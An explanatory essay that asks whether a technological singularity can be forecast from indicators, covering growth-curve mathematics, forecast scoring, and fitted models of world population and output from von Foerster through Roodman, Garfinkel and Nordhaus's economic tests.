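# Can a technological singularity be forecast from measurable indicators?

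## What a singularity forecast claims and what an indicator must do

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological progress accelerates so much that earlier trends and experience stop being a guide. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word in roughly this way in the 1950s, and science fiction writers, computer scientists and philosophers later took it up. In most current versions, artificially intelligent machines take over research, including research into better machines, and progress speeds up. Some forecasters expect this within decades and others within a century or so, while many economists and computer scientists doubt that it will happen. A related term, transformative AI, means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This is a less demanding standard, because growth after the industrial revolution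 eventually became steady enough to extrapolate.

Both kinds of forecast often rely on an indicator, a quantity that people measure repeatedly in the same way and whose changes they treat as evidence about a later outcome. Forecasters have used world output, the price of a calculation, counts of scientific papers and the test scores of AI systems. How strongly an indicator can support a forecast depends first on which claim the forecaster is making.

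### The claims behind the word

Von Neumann's version of the singularity is recorded in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. His one-sentence account includes no date, quantity or mechanism.

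The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers later set out this reasoning premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010), and pointed out that it assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. He also distinguished it from a "speed explosion", in which human-level machines design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next processors sooner. Intelligence, unlike processing speed, has no agreed unit, so a statistician cannot plot the growth Good described until someone chooses a measure.

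The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge saw the singularity mainly as a limit on prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded". No data series measures how unpredictable the world will be after an event that has not happened. But data can track the approach to that event, and Vinge based his own date range (2005 to 2030) largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

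The inventor Ray Kurzweil came closer to specifying an indicator. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that progress compounds because each stage of technology provides the tools for the next, and he proposed to track it through computing speed per unit of cost, which is measurable. His broader statement, that the rate of "paradigm shifts" doubles about every decade, is much harder to measure because someone has to decide what counts as a paradigm shift. He also stated that growth rates "remain finite" and described the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". But an exponential curve has no such phase, since any stretch of it looks like any other once the axis is rescaled. Getting a date from the curve therefore requires a threshold from outside it, such as the point at which a thousand dollars of computing matches Kurzweil's estimate of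 the capacity of a human brain.

Economists' definition of a singularity needs the least interpretation, because it depends on economic growth, which statistical offices already measure. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) defines the singularity as a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply as improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy.

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term, including a shift to a new form of organisation and a crisis brought on by rising complexity. Sandberg judged that historical data on the pace of change probably cannot support or dispute the intelligence explosion or the limit on prediction. Both concern something that has not started, whereas Kurzweil's version and the growth version describe a process that should already appear in the historical record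 or will appear there when it happens.

The claims can also conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), observed that a person who extends today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts the strong forms of both Vinge's claim and Good's. Vinge's claim implies that no such prediction is possible, and Good's implies that progress would accelerate beyond the old trend. Evidence for one version therefore does not automatically support the others. If computing keeps getting cheaper on schedule, that supports Kurzweil's trend but provides little evidence about whether a machine can redesign itself.

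### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. A quantity that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, and at every future date it is finite. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with the level reached. The usual equation is

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

where x is the level, a is a constant and b is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^b. With b = 0 the rate never changes and the curve is exponential. With b above zero, every rise in x raises the rate, which raises x faster.

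The curve then reaches infinity at a finite date, and a few lines of algebra give that date. Call the starting level x₀ and the initial growth rate g, so that g = a·x₀^b. Rearranging the equation and integrating from time zero gives

x₀^(−b) − x^(−b) = a·b·t

As x grows without limit, x^(−b) shrinks to nothing. What remains is t = x₀^(−b)/(a·b), which is the same as

t* = 1/(b·g)

The level on the way there is x(t) = x₀·(1 − b·g·t)^(−1/b).

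With an initial growth rate of 2% a year (g = 0.02), the blow-up comes after 1/0.02 = 50 years if b = 1, and after 100 years if b = 0.5. When b = 1, the date is finite because each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, in an infinite series that adds up to 50. Chalmers's speed explosion follows the same arithmetic. If processors double in speed after two years, then after one, then after six months, and so on, the whole series takes four years.

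Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Growth economists have often chosen equations that exclude infinities for this reason, and Sandberg criticised them for it. He noted that theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists read as marking where the theory stops applying. A hyperbola could describe a century of growth accurately and fail only near the end, when some factor outside the model takes over. The blow-up date is best read as a date by which growth must have stopped following the hyperbola.

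The practical problem is at the other end of the curve. The table below follows four quantities that all start at 1 and initially grow at 2% a year. One is an S-curve, which rises like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling, here ten times the starting level.

| Years elapsed | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic, b = 0.5 | Hyperbolic, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
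| 25 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 2.13 | 2.23 | 2.78 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.48 | 2.66 | 3.84 | 50.00 |

After ten years, the most explosive of the four has grown to 1.25 times its starting value, compared with 1.22 for the exponential. A measurement error of a little over 2% would hide that gap, and most long historical series have larger errors. The two are easy to tell apart by year 40, but the blow-up is then only ten years away. Small errors in the inputs also change the forecast date greatly. If the data are consistent with any growth rate between 1.5% and 2.5% and any b between 0.5 and 1, the blow-up could come anywhere from 40 to 133 years after the start.

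The S-curve is harder still to rule out. Its standard form is the logistic equation, dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when x is far below K. While x is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential, so early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. In the example, raising the ceiling from ten times the starting level to a hundred times changes the level after ten years by about 0.2%.

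Kurzweil accepted that each individual technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new one takes over as the old one flattens, so growth across the series stays exponential. This may be right for computing. It also makes the claim harder to test, because a technology that levels off counts against it only if no successor appears, and the argument includes no deadline for that.

Other shapes are also possible. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), showed that the neat division between exponential and hyperbolic growth arises because the equation above always raises the level to a power. Replacing x^(1+b) with x·log(x) gives double exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the curve eventually outgrows any exponential, yet remains finite at every date. A measure of AI ability that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30%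 in the month after, and continued in that pattern, would also remain finite at every date, although its first months would look like the start of a hyperbola.

If a quantity x grows at a speed f(x) that is always positive, the time it takes to grow from x₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(x) between those limits. Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if that integral is finite. The integral covers levels of x that nobody has observed, so a finite stretch of data cannot show whether it is finite unless we already know the form of f. Ord still counted measured acceleration as some evidence for an explosion and measured slowing as some evidence against one, but he rejected the inference that a rising growth rate means a vertical asymptote lies ahead.

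He added a physical consideration that the smooth equations leave out. Each generation of a system helps to build the next, and this takes time. If that time cannot fall below some positive minimum, only finitely many improvements fit before a given date, and no blow-up can occur however large each improvement is. The time between generations is therefore worth tracking, and Ord suggested requiring AI companies to report it.

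### What an indicator needs

The early shape of a curve is weak evidence of its later course, so a forecaster needs other reasons to trust a series. The series should have a stable definition, a stated link to the outcome, and a record of successful forecasts, and it should change before the outcome occurs.

An indicator has a stable definition if it measures the same thing in the same way throughout. Vinge offered a symptom of the approaching singularity that has no such definition. He thought radical ideas once took decades to spread and now took about eighteen months, though he conceded that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The scale is also part of the definition. Ord gave the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly a straight line in Elo points, the standard rating. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a fixed opponent,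 and on that measure the same progress is exponential. So whether a technology is "accelerating" can depend on which of two reasonable scales a researcher picks.

Taking the logarithm of a curve does not change whether it reaches infinity at a finite date, so this property is more robust. It can still mislead, because another measure of the same progress may stay finite. For example, when a machine stops making mistakes at its task, its average time between failures goes to infinity, but its reliability reaches only 100%.

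Many proposals only weakly link their indicator to the outcome. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI forecasting, argued in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that no metric of how transformative AI has become rises regularly every year, so there is no such trend to extend to a date. He proposed looking for an underlying quantity with a threshold. Water at 150°F shows no bubbles, but someone who has watched it warm from 70°F can forecast them because the boiling point, 212°F, is known from physics.

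No comparable figure is generally accepted for AI. Kurzweil's threshold was hardware equal to the brain. Chalmers replied to arguments of this kind that software was the larger bottleneck, which made hardware trends a poor guide. Machines also haven't developed in the order that people progress through school, so school exams are a poor yardstick. They beat the best humans at chess long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats in photographs.

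A link between an indicator and a singularity is more useful when its author also says what would count against it. Vinge wrote that if machine intelligence proved out of reach, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex design work.

A leading indicator changes before the outcome it is meant to signal. Karnofsky's example is the COVID-19 case count in January 2020, which was growing exponentially while cases were still few and hospitals were coping. Economic growth is a weaker leading indicator. In the economists' version, the singularity is itself a jump in growth, so the growth rate is more useful for confirming it than for predicting it.

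An indicator could give warning if the acceleration were gradual. The formula for t* gives the time remaining from any point on the curve when the current growth rate replaces the initial one. With b = 1, growth of 4% a year leaves 25 years and growth of 10% leaves ten. An abrupt change would give less warning. Vinge thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers who caused it. Yudkowsky, in a sketch that Sandberg reports, argued that machine ability could rise at a steady pace from a very low level, attract little notice, and then quickly cross the narrow range of human ability.

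A record of success is the hardest thing to establish, because no singularity has yet occurred. Election forecasters can check hundreds of polls against past results, but Karnofsky acknowledged that he had nothing comparable for forecasting AI over decades. People can still examine how well an indicator or a forecaster has predicted smaller, nearer outcomes.

### Scoring forecasts

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date when someone can judge whether it came true. That judgment is called resolution. Vague forecasts are hard to resolve because two honest judges can disagree about whether a prediction such as "computers will transform education by 2020" came true.

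A *hindcast* avoids the wait by having a method forecast a past period whose outcome is known, using only data available before that period. Suppose a component cost $100 in 1990 and $50 in 2000. Given only those two figures, a method that assumes the price halves every decade forecasts $25 for 2010. If the true price in 2010 was $30, the method missed by $5. However, whoever runs the test usually knows the outcome, and the test is fair only if that knowledge played no part in choosing the method. Sandberg warned that people pick data points to fit their expectations, and that believers in a particular kind of singularity may be the most likely to look for models of it.

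Judging whether an error of $5 is good requires a *baseline*, a simple rule that a forecast must beat to show skill. The rule "no change" would have forecast $50 and missed by $20, so the halving method did better. It shows no skill against the rule "the trend continues", because here the two are the same rule.

Many forecasts are probabilities, and a single outcome can rarely prove a probability wrong. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events and about 70 of them occur, she is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 occur, she was overconfident.

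However, someone who knows that half of all such events happen can be perfectly calibrated by answering "50%" every time, without telling anyone which events to expect. *Discrimination* is the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is based on how well the forecasts rank the first group above the second. Suppose a forecaster gave probabilities of 80% and 40% to two events that happened, and 50% and 10% to two that did not. There are four ways to pair an event that happened with one that did not, and the one that happened had the higher probability in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Halving all four probabilities would not change the AUC, because their order would stay the same, but it could ruin the calibration.

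Both measures need many resolved forecasts, and the AUC needs some events that happened and some that did not. A forecast of a singularity in 2060 is a single forecast that will not resolve for decades. Until then, the forecaster can be scored only on other questions and must argue that skill on those questions carries over to forecasting a singularity.

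## Growth curves fitted to centuries of population and output

World population and world output have the longest records of any indicators in this debate, and forecasters have used both to predict the date of a singularity. The best-known of those dates, Friday, 13 November 2026, has already passed. It comes from a November 1960 article in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois, who calculated that human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

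### The 1960 population curve

Most animal populations level off. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so their numbers follow an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues suspected that humans were different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population might grow faster. To test this they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve with the smallest squared errors. They arrived at

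N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is the hyperbolic growth equation with b very close to 1. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. The date itself had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day meant nothing.

The three also wrote that, with the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the three had chosen the shape of the curve after seeing the whole record, which none of those rulers could have seen.

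The forecast did well for more than three decades. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when about 3 billion were alive, and population stayed a little above the curve for years afterwards. In 1987 the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s, and population fell below the curve around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found population still ahead in 1994. Population was so close to the curve then that small differences between population estimates could explain the disagreement.

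After that, the formula's figures and the actual population diverged quickly. The formula gives 63 billion people for the start of 2024, when the world had about 8 billion. On 13 November 2026, the population was still only a little over 8 billion. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports that the United Nations expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

The growth rate departed from the formula earlier than the total did. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining until its singularity date, which passes 2.1% around 1980 and 3% around 1994. Actual growth had therefore fallen below the required rate by 1980 at the latest, while total population stayed on or above the curve for more than a decade longer.

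Population fell below the curve because people had fewer children. Better medicine, hygiene and food had raised growth by keeping more children alive, and once parents could expect their children to survive, they chose smaller families. Demographers call this shift from high to low death and birth rates the demographic transition. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and his colleagues had written that births would have to fall by about half to hold population steady, so they knew that falling births could make their forecast wrong. But their equation had no term for such a fall, and nothing in two thousand years of population totals indicated that one was about to begin.

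### More people, more ideas

The 1960 article said little about how cooperation speeds up growth. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism based on two assumptions. The first is that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop anyone else from using it. A population twice as large should then produce about twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limited population for most of history, so better farming led to more people and left incomes near subsistence.

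A short derivation shows why these assumptions give a hyperbola. Let output be A·N^α, where A is the level of technology, N is population, and α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Output per person is then A·N^(α−1). If this always returns to subsistence, A must grow (1 − α) times as fast as N. And if every person adds to technology at the same rate c, then A grows at the rate c·N. Putting the two together gives

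growth rate of N = c·N / (1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to the population, which is the hyperbolic equation with b = 1.

Kremer tested this on a population series reaching back a million years. Using the data up to 1960, he estimated b at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. He also compared societies that had no technological contact and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than the curve is, because it doesn't rely on a single world total. However, few societies stayed isolated long enough to be compared this way.

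The mechanism is a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. The demographic transition broke the loop because higher output no longer led to more people.

Output per person kept rising after population growth slowed, so researchers also turned to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) found that world output grew in proportion to the square of world population, but only until 1973. If population is proportional to 1 over the time remaining, output is proportional to 1 over the square of that time, which corresponds to b = 0.5. Johansen and Sornette (2000) fitted both population and economic series in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* and obtained a singularity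 in 2052, give or take ten years.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, saw the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, last revised 2000), he fitted a combination of three exponential curves, which he called growth modes, to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Brad De Long, but Hanson replaced the oldest with figures that drew partly on genetic evidence.

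| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | Became the largest part of output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

Two further constants determine how abruptly one mode replaces another. In Hanson's fit, farming replaced hunting sharply, perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour, while industry is replacing farming very gradually. The model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Some of this advantage is expected because the model has eight adjustable constants, compared with two or three for a hyperbola.

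If another growth mode follows, and the speed-up resembles earlier ones, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the final version of his paper, from December 2000, Hanson refers to a doubling time in days and calls the evidence weak. The forecast is based on three earlier ratios of doubling times, one of which compares human hunters with the evolution of animal brains. The timing is even less certain. One extrapolation method gave dates of 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and others gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

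Hanson also ran a hindcast using only the data up to 1900. His preferred model forecast that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, and a simpler sum of four exponentials forecast 35-fold growth. The actual growth in his data was 37-fold. The preferred model placed the takeover by industry in 2060 instead of 2020, but its estimate of industry's doubling time was close to the one from the fit to all the data. Hanson concluded that the method was better at estimating growth rates than dates. The test was not blind, since he had chosen both models knowing the twentieth century's growth. De Long had also added a fourfold increase between 1800 and 2000 to allow for new and better goods, so part of the acceleration in the series came from De Long's rough adjustment.

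Growth since then has not moved towards the pace of the industrial mode, in which output doubles every 6.3 years, or grows by almost 12% a year. On figures that leave out De Long's adjustment, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Hanson expected a slow transition, so this does not clearly refute his model.

### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to the hyperbola and added chance. An ordinary curve fit treats a plague or an early invention as a temporary departure from a fixed path. In reality such an event changes everything that follows, because later growth starts from a different level. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore used an equation of roughly this form:

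growth rate of output = s·Y^b + δ + random shock

Here Y is world output, s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ allows for gradual loss or gain. The exponent b has the same role as in the smooth hyperbola, but chance can delay or speed up the explosion by thousands of years.

Roodman's preferred data begin in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion (4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year) and end in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. He estimated b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the model's possible futures, and the 95% range for that median date runs from 2031 to 2063. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. This figure holds only if the equation is correct and stays correct, which is in doubt.

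He repeated the estimate with different data:

| Data | Estimate of b | Median date of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
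| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series from 10,000 BCE, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE to 2019 | about 0.5 | 2175 |

The predicted date of the explosion moved later as more data were added. With data up to 2000, the preferred model put it 31 years away, and after another 19 years of data it was still 28 years away. De Long's series gave 2022, which has passed without an explosion. The date also depends heavily on the indicator, because the fall in birth rates pushes the date for population more than a century beyond the date for output.

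Most of the historical output figures fall close to the middle of the model's predictions, but the high and low misses are grouped by period, when they would be scattered at random if the model were right. For each figure, Roodman fitted the model to the earlier data and checked where the figure fell among the predicted values. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so growth during the industrial revolution was much faster than the model predicted from earlier data. The four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions.

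The formula t* = 1/(b·g) gives a rough estimate of how far recent growth has fallen short of the hyperbola. A smooth hyperbola with b = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 requires growth of 6.5% in 2019. Actual growth averaged about 3.7% between 2000 and 2019. If we restart the hyperbola in 2019 from this lower rate, it reaches infinity around 2070.

Roodman did not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources to a simulated economy and let production use them up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could surge or crash. His colleague Tom Davidson used the model to make a forecast that is easier to check. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

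### How much rests on ancient estimates

All these long fits depend on figures for periods when almost nobody counted people, let alone output. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, De Long's and the project that the economic historian Angus Maddison began. Maddison's pre-1500 figures draw heavily on a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer and Roodman used the same atlas, so any agreement between their curves about ancient times largely reflects one set of estimates.

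The ancient output figures are not independent of the population figures. De Long inferred early income per person from population growth, and Roodman filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose along with population. A curve fitted to output before about 1500 is therefore mostly another fit to population.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel concluded that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE ultimately come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined newer archaeological data, some of which use radiocarbon dates to track population, and found that the better-grounded series fit steady acceleration slightly worse than the older ones. Overall, he judged that we know very little about growth rates before modern times.

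Roodman's checks address part of this objection. He lowered and then raised the older figures, changing the most ancient ones by a factor of about 2.7, and the median date moved by only three or four years. But each test shifted all the figures in the same direction, so the tests don't rule out that one ancient figure is too high and the next too low, which could create or hide an acceleration between them.

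We can't tell from the early record whether growth was already accelerating well before the industrial revolution, because the population figure for the year 1 is too uncertain. On the standard estimates, population grew faster between the years 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, which looks like gradual acceleration. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defended the hyperbolic reading in a reply to Garfinkel, accepted that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the figure for the year 1 could remove this difference. Roodman's uncertainty range for that date was plus or minus 75%, which is wide enough to include such an error.

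### One accelerating curve or separate phases

Garfinkel proposed instead that growth rates rose once, in the centuries around the industrial revolution, and that earlier growth was not part of a long hyperbolic trend. He thought this explanation fitted the evidence at least as well as the hyperbolic one. If he is right, history contains one large, poorly understood jump and gives much less reason to expect another.

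Christiano disagreed mainly because of the period after 1500, for which the data are better. Growth sped up over several centuries, and he argued that a model with three constant growth rates fits this badly. A model with more adjustable constants should fit better for that reason alone, so it needs a clear advantage before we prefer it. Garfinkel did not insist on neat exponentials. He thought the most likely alternative to a hyperbola was irregular growth within each era, below some rough maximum rate.

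Part of the dispute was about the value of b. Roodman pointed out in reply that Garfinkel's essay mostly tests whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which means b = 1. Any b above zero is enough for a singularity, so evidence against Kremer's value of 1 is not evidence against Roodman's 0.55. Roodman also complained that Garfinkel had not specified a statistical model, so nobody could calculate how much more likely the data were under one account than the other. He conceded, though, that growth might accelerate in episodes, and that the episodes might all be over.

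Growth that came in phases could still lead to a singularity if each new phase arrives sooner and brings faster growth than the last, as in Hanson's extrapolation. The phases could then converge on a finite date, much as a hyperbola's doublings do. The disagreement that matters for forecasting is whether some process keeps producing accelerations. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, called the record a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the centuries after 1500, but it seems to overstate the fit for earlier millennia.

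### The slowdown and the argument from AI

The recent data are far better than the ancient data, and they are hard to reconcile with a hyperbola, on which each doubling must take less time than the one before. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano listed how long each doubling of world output had taken since the year 0, using De Long's figures without the adjustment for new goods. The doublings took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the last ending in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that had already taken more than 20 when he wrote.

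The version of Roodman's paper that appeared online in May 2026 still has the text and data of June 2020, so his estimate has not been updated. A newer study of a related quantity gives less support for acceleration. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grows by a constant amount instead of a constant percentage. If productivity gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% when it is at 100 and by 1% when it reaches 200. In the growth equation this corresponds to b = −1. They also found that professional forecasts follow the additive pattern and that the additive model gives more useful long-term predictions than the exponential one.

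This does not directly overturn a fit to world output, which also depends on labor and capital. Nor does it exclude sudden changes. Philippon (2022) had earlier found in *Additive Growth* that productivity in the distant past rose along a series of straight lines, with the yearly gain changing from one line to the next. But in the modern data, productivity, the part of the economy closest to Kremer's "more ideas", shows no tendency to rise faster as its level increases.

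One explanation of the slowdown allows for explosive growth later. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that growth accelerated for ten thousand years because more output led to more labour, capital and technology, which in turn raised output. The demographic transition then stopped extra output from producing more people. New ideas also take more and more research effort to find, so a workforce that grows at a steady rate produces roughly steady growth. On this account, the hyperbola failed because the feedback from output to labour was lost, and AI could restore it. If machines can do people's work, including research, an economy can use extra output to add workers by building more machines.

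The argument fits both the long acceleration and the recent slowdown, which is a strength, but neither can confirm it because Davidson knew about both when he made it. It also depends on AI replacing people in nearly all important tasks, since a few tasks that only humans can do might hold back the rest. A more precise fit to the historical data won't settle this, because the data include no period when machines replaced human thought on a large scale.

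A sustained rise in the growth of world output would support this hypothesis if it came while the stock of AI labour was growing and the human workforce was growing slowly or shrinking. A doubling of output in less than 15 years would be the first to beat the one that ended in 1975. Such a doubling would take years to observe, but an earlier sign might appear in one part of the economy. In the exchange with Garfinkel, Christiano imagined an automated sector that doubles every year or two. When it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to overall growth, but at 1% it adds only about half a point, which ordinary booms and recessions could easily hide. Hanson had likewise expected a new growth mode to show up on a small scale before it affected the total. He added that most fast-growing activities slow down as they become large relative to the economy around them,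 so the sector would have to keep growing fast as its share increased.

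## Economic tests for an approaching singularity

A curve fitted to world output can show that growth is speeding up, but not why. In a 2015 working paper, published as a journal article in 2021, the Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out what else should change in an economy that computers were taking over. Statistical offices already publish most of the quantities he listed, such as the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and he checked them for the United States. He concluded that the singularity is not near and that his tests could give early warning of one.

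### Substitution between information and other inputs

Cheaper computing doesn't have to speed up the whole economy. Production also needs labour, energy and materials, and, as Nordhaus pointed out, consumers still need food, which electronic output cannot replace. The effect depends on how readily firms replace other inputs with information as its price falls. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using 2% more computing per worker, the elasticity is 2 and computing's share of costs rises. If they use only 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5 and the share falls.

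The table shows an economy with one unit of labour and a growing amount of information. Each input earns half of all income at the start. If L is labour and I is information, output is (½√I + ½√L)² when the elasticity of substitution is 2, and 2/(1/I + 1/L) when it is 0.5.

| Information | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Information's share of income | Output, elasticity 2 | Information's share of income |
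|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 30.25 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.01% | 2,550 | 99% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, labour becomes the bottleneck, so no amount of information can raise output above 2, and labour earns nearly all the income. With an elasticity of 2, output eventually rises almost in proportion to information. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the income shares stay at 50% and steady improvement in information produces steady growth.

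Growth accelerates, in the elastic case, because the economy produces its own information capital. In Nordhaus's model people save a fraction s of output Y and turn it into machines. Call the number of machines K and the quality of each one A, and let quality improve at a constant rate h. Once information earns nearly all the income, output is close to c·A·K, where c is a constant. The stock of machines then grows at the rate s·Y/K, which equals s·c·A. Leaving out wear and tear,

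growth rate of Y = h + s·c·A

Because A keeps rising, the growth rate does too. If quality improves by 10% a year and saving adds 6% a year to the stock of machines, output grows by 16%. Seven years later, quality has doubled, the same saving rate adds 12%, and output grows by 22%. After another seven years, it grows by 34%. Output follows a double exponential curve but stays finite at every date, so dating the singularity requires a threshold growth rate, which Nordhaus set at 20% a year.

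He also ran a simulation with a constant workforce, machine quality improving by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerated, although labour's share of income shrank towards zero.

The same reasoning applies to consumer spending. If consumers spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest, consumption growth would speed up. Nordhaus compared prices and spending across 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012, and found that the share spent on the categories with the fastest price declines had fallen slightly. He estimated that this slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. Even a rising share would not have indicated a singularity, because consumption growth could not have exceeded the growth rate of the fastest-improving sector.

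### The tests and their results

Summaries of the production tests disagree because Nordhaus changed the list between drafts. The 2015 draft had six, plus the consumption test, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The January 2017 revision also had six, but it replaced the tests for capital goods prices and wage growth with the elasticity of substitution and a check for mismeasurement. The published version kept the revised six, according to *Tracking the economic singularity*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab website that follows some of them. Across all versions there are eight different production tests, four of which appear in every version.

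| Test | Prediction | US data | Result | Projected crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above one | Close to one | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
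| Ratio of capital to output | Rising ever faster | Slow fall since 1960 | Negative | None |
| Information's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Slow rise | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Mismeasurement | Fast productivity growth outside information technology | No broad rise up to 2014 | Negative | None |
| Prices of capital goods (2015 only) | Falling fast | Slow fall outside computers | Negative | None |
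| Wage growth (2015 only) | Accelerating | Slowing | Negative | None |

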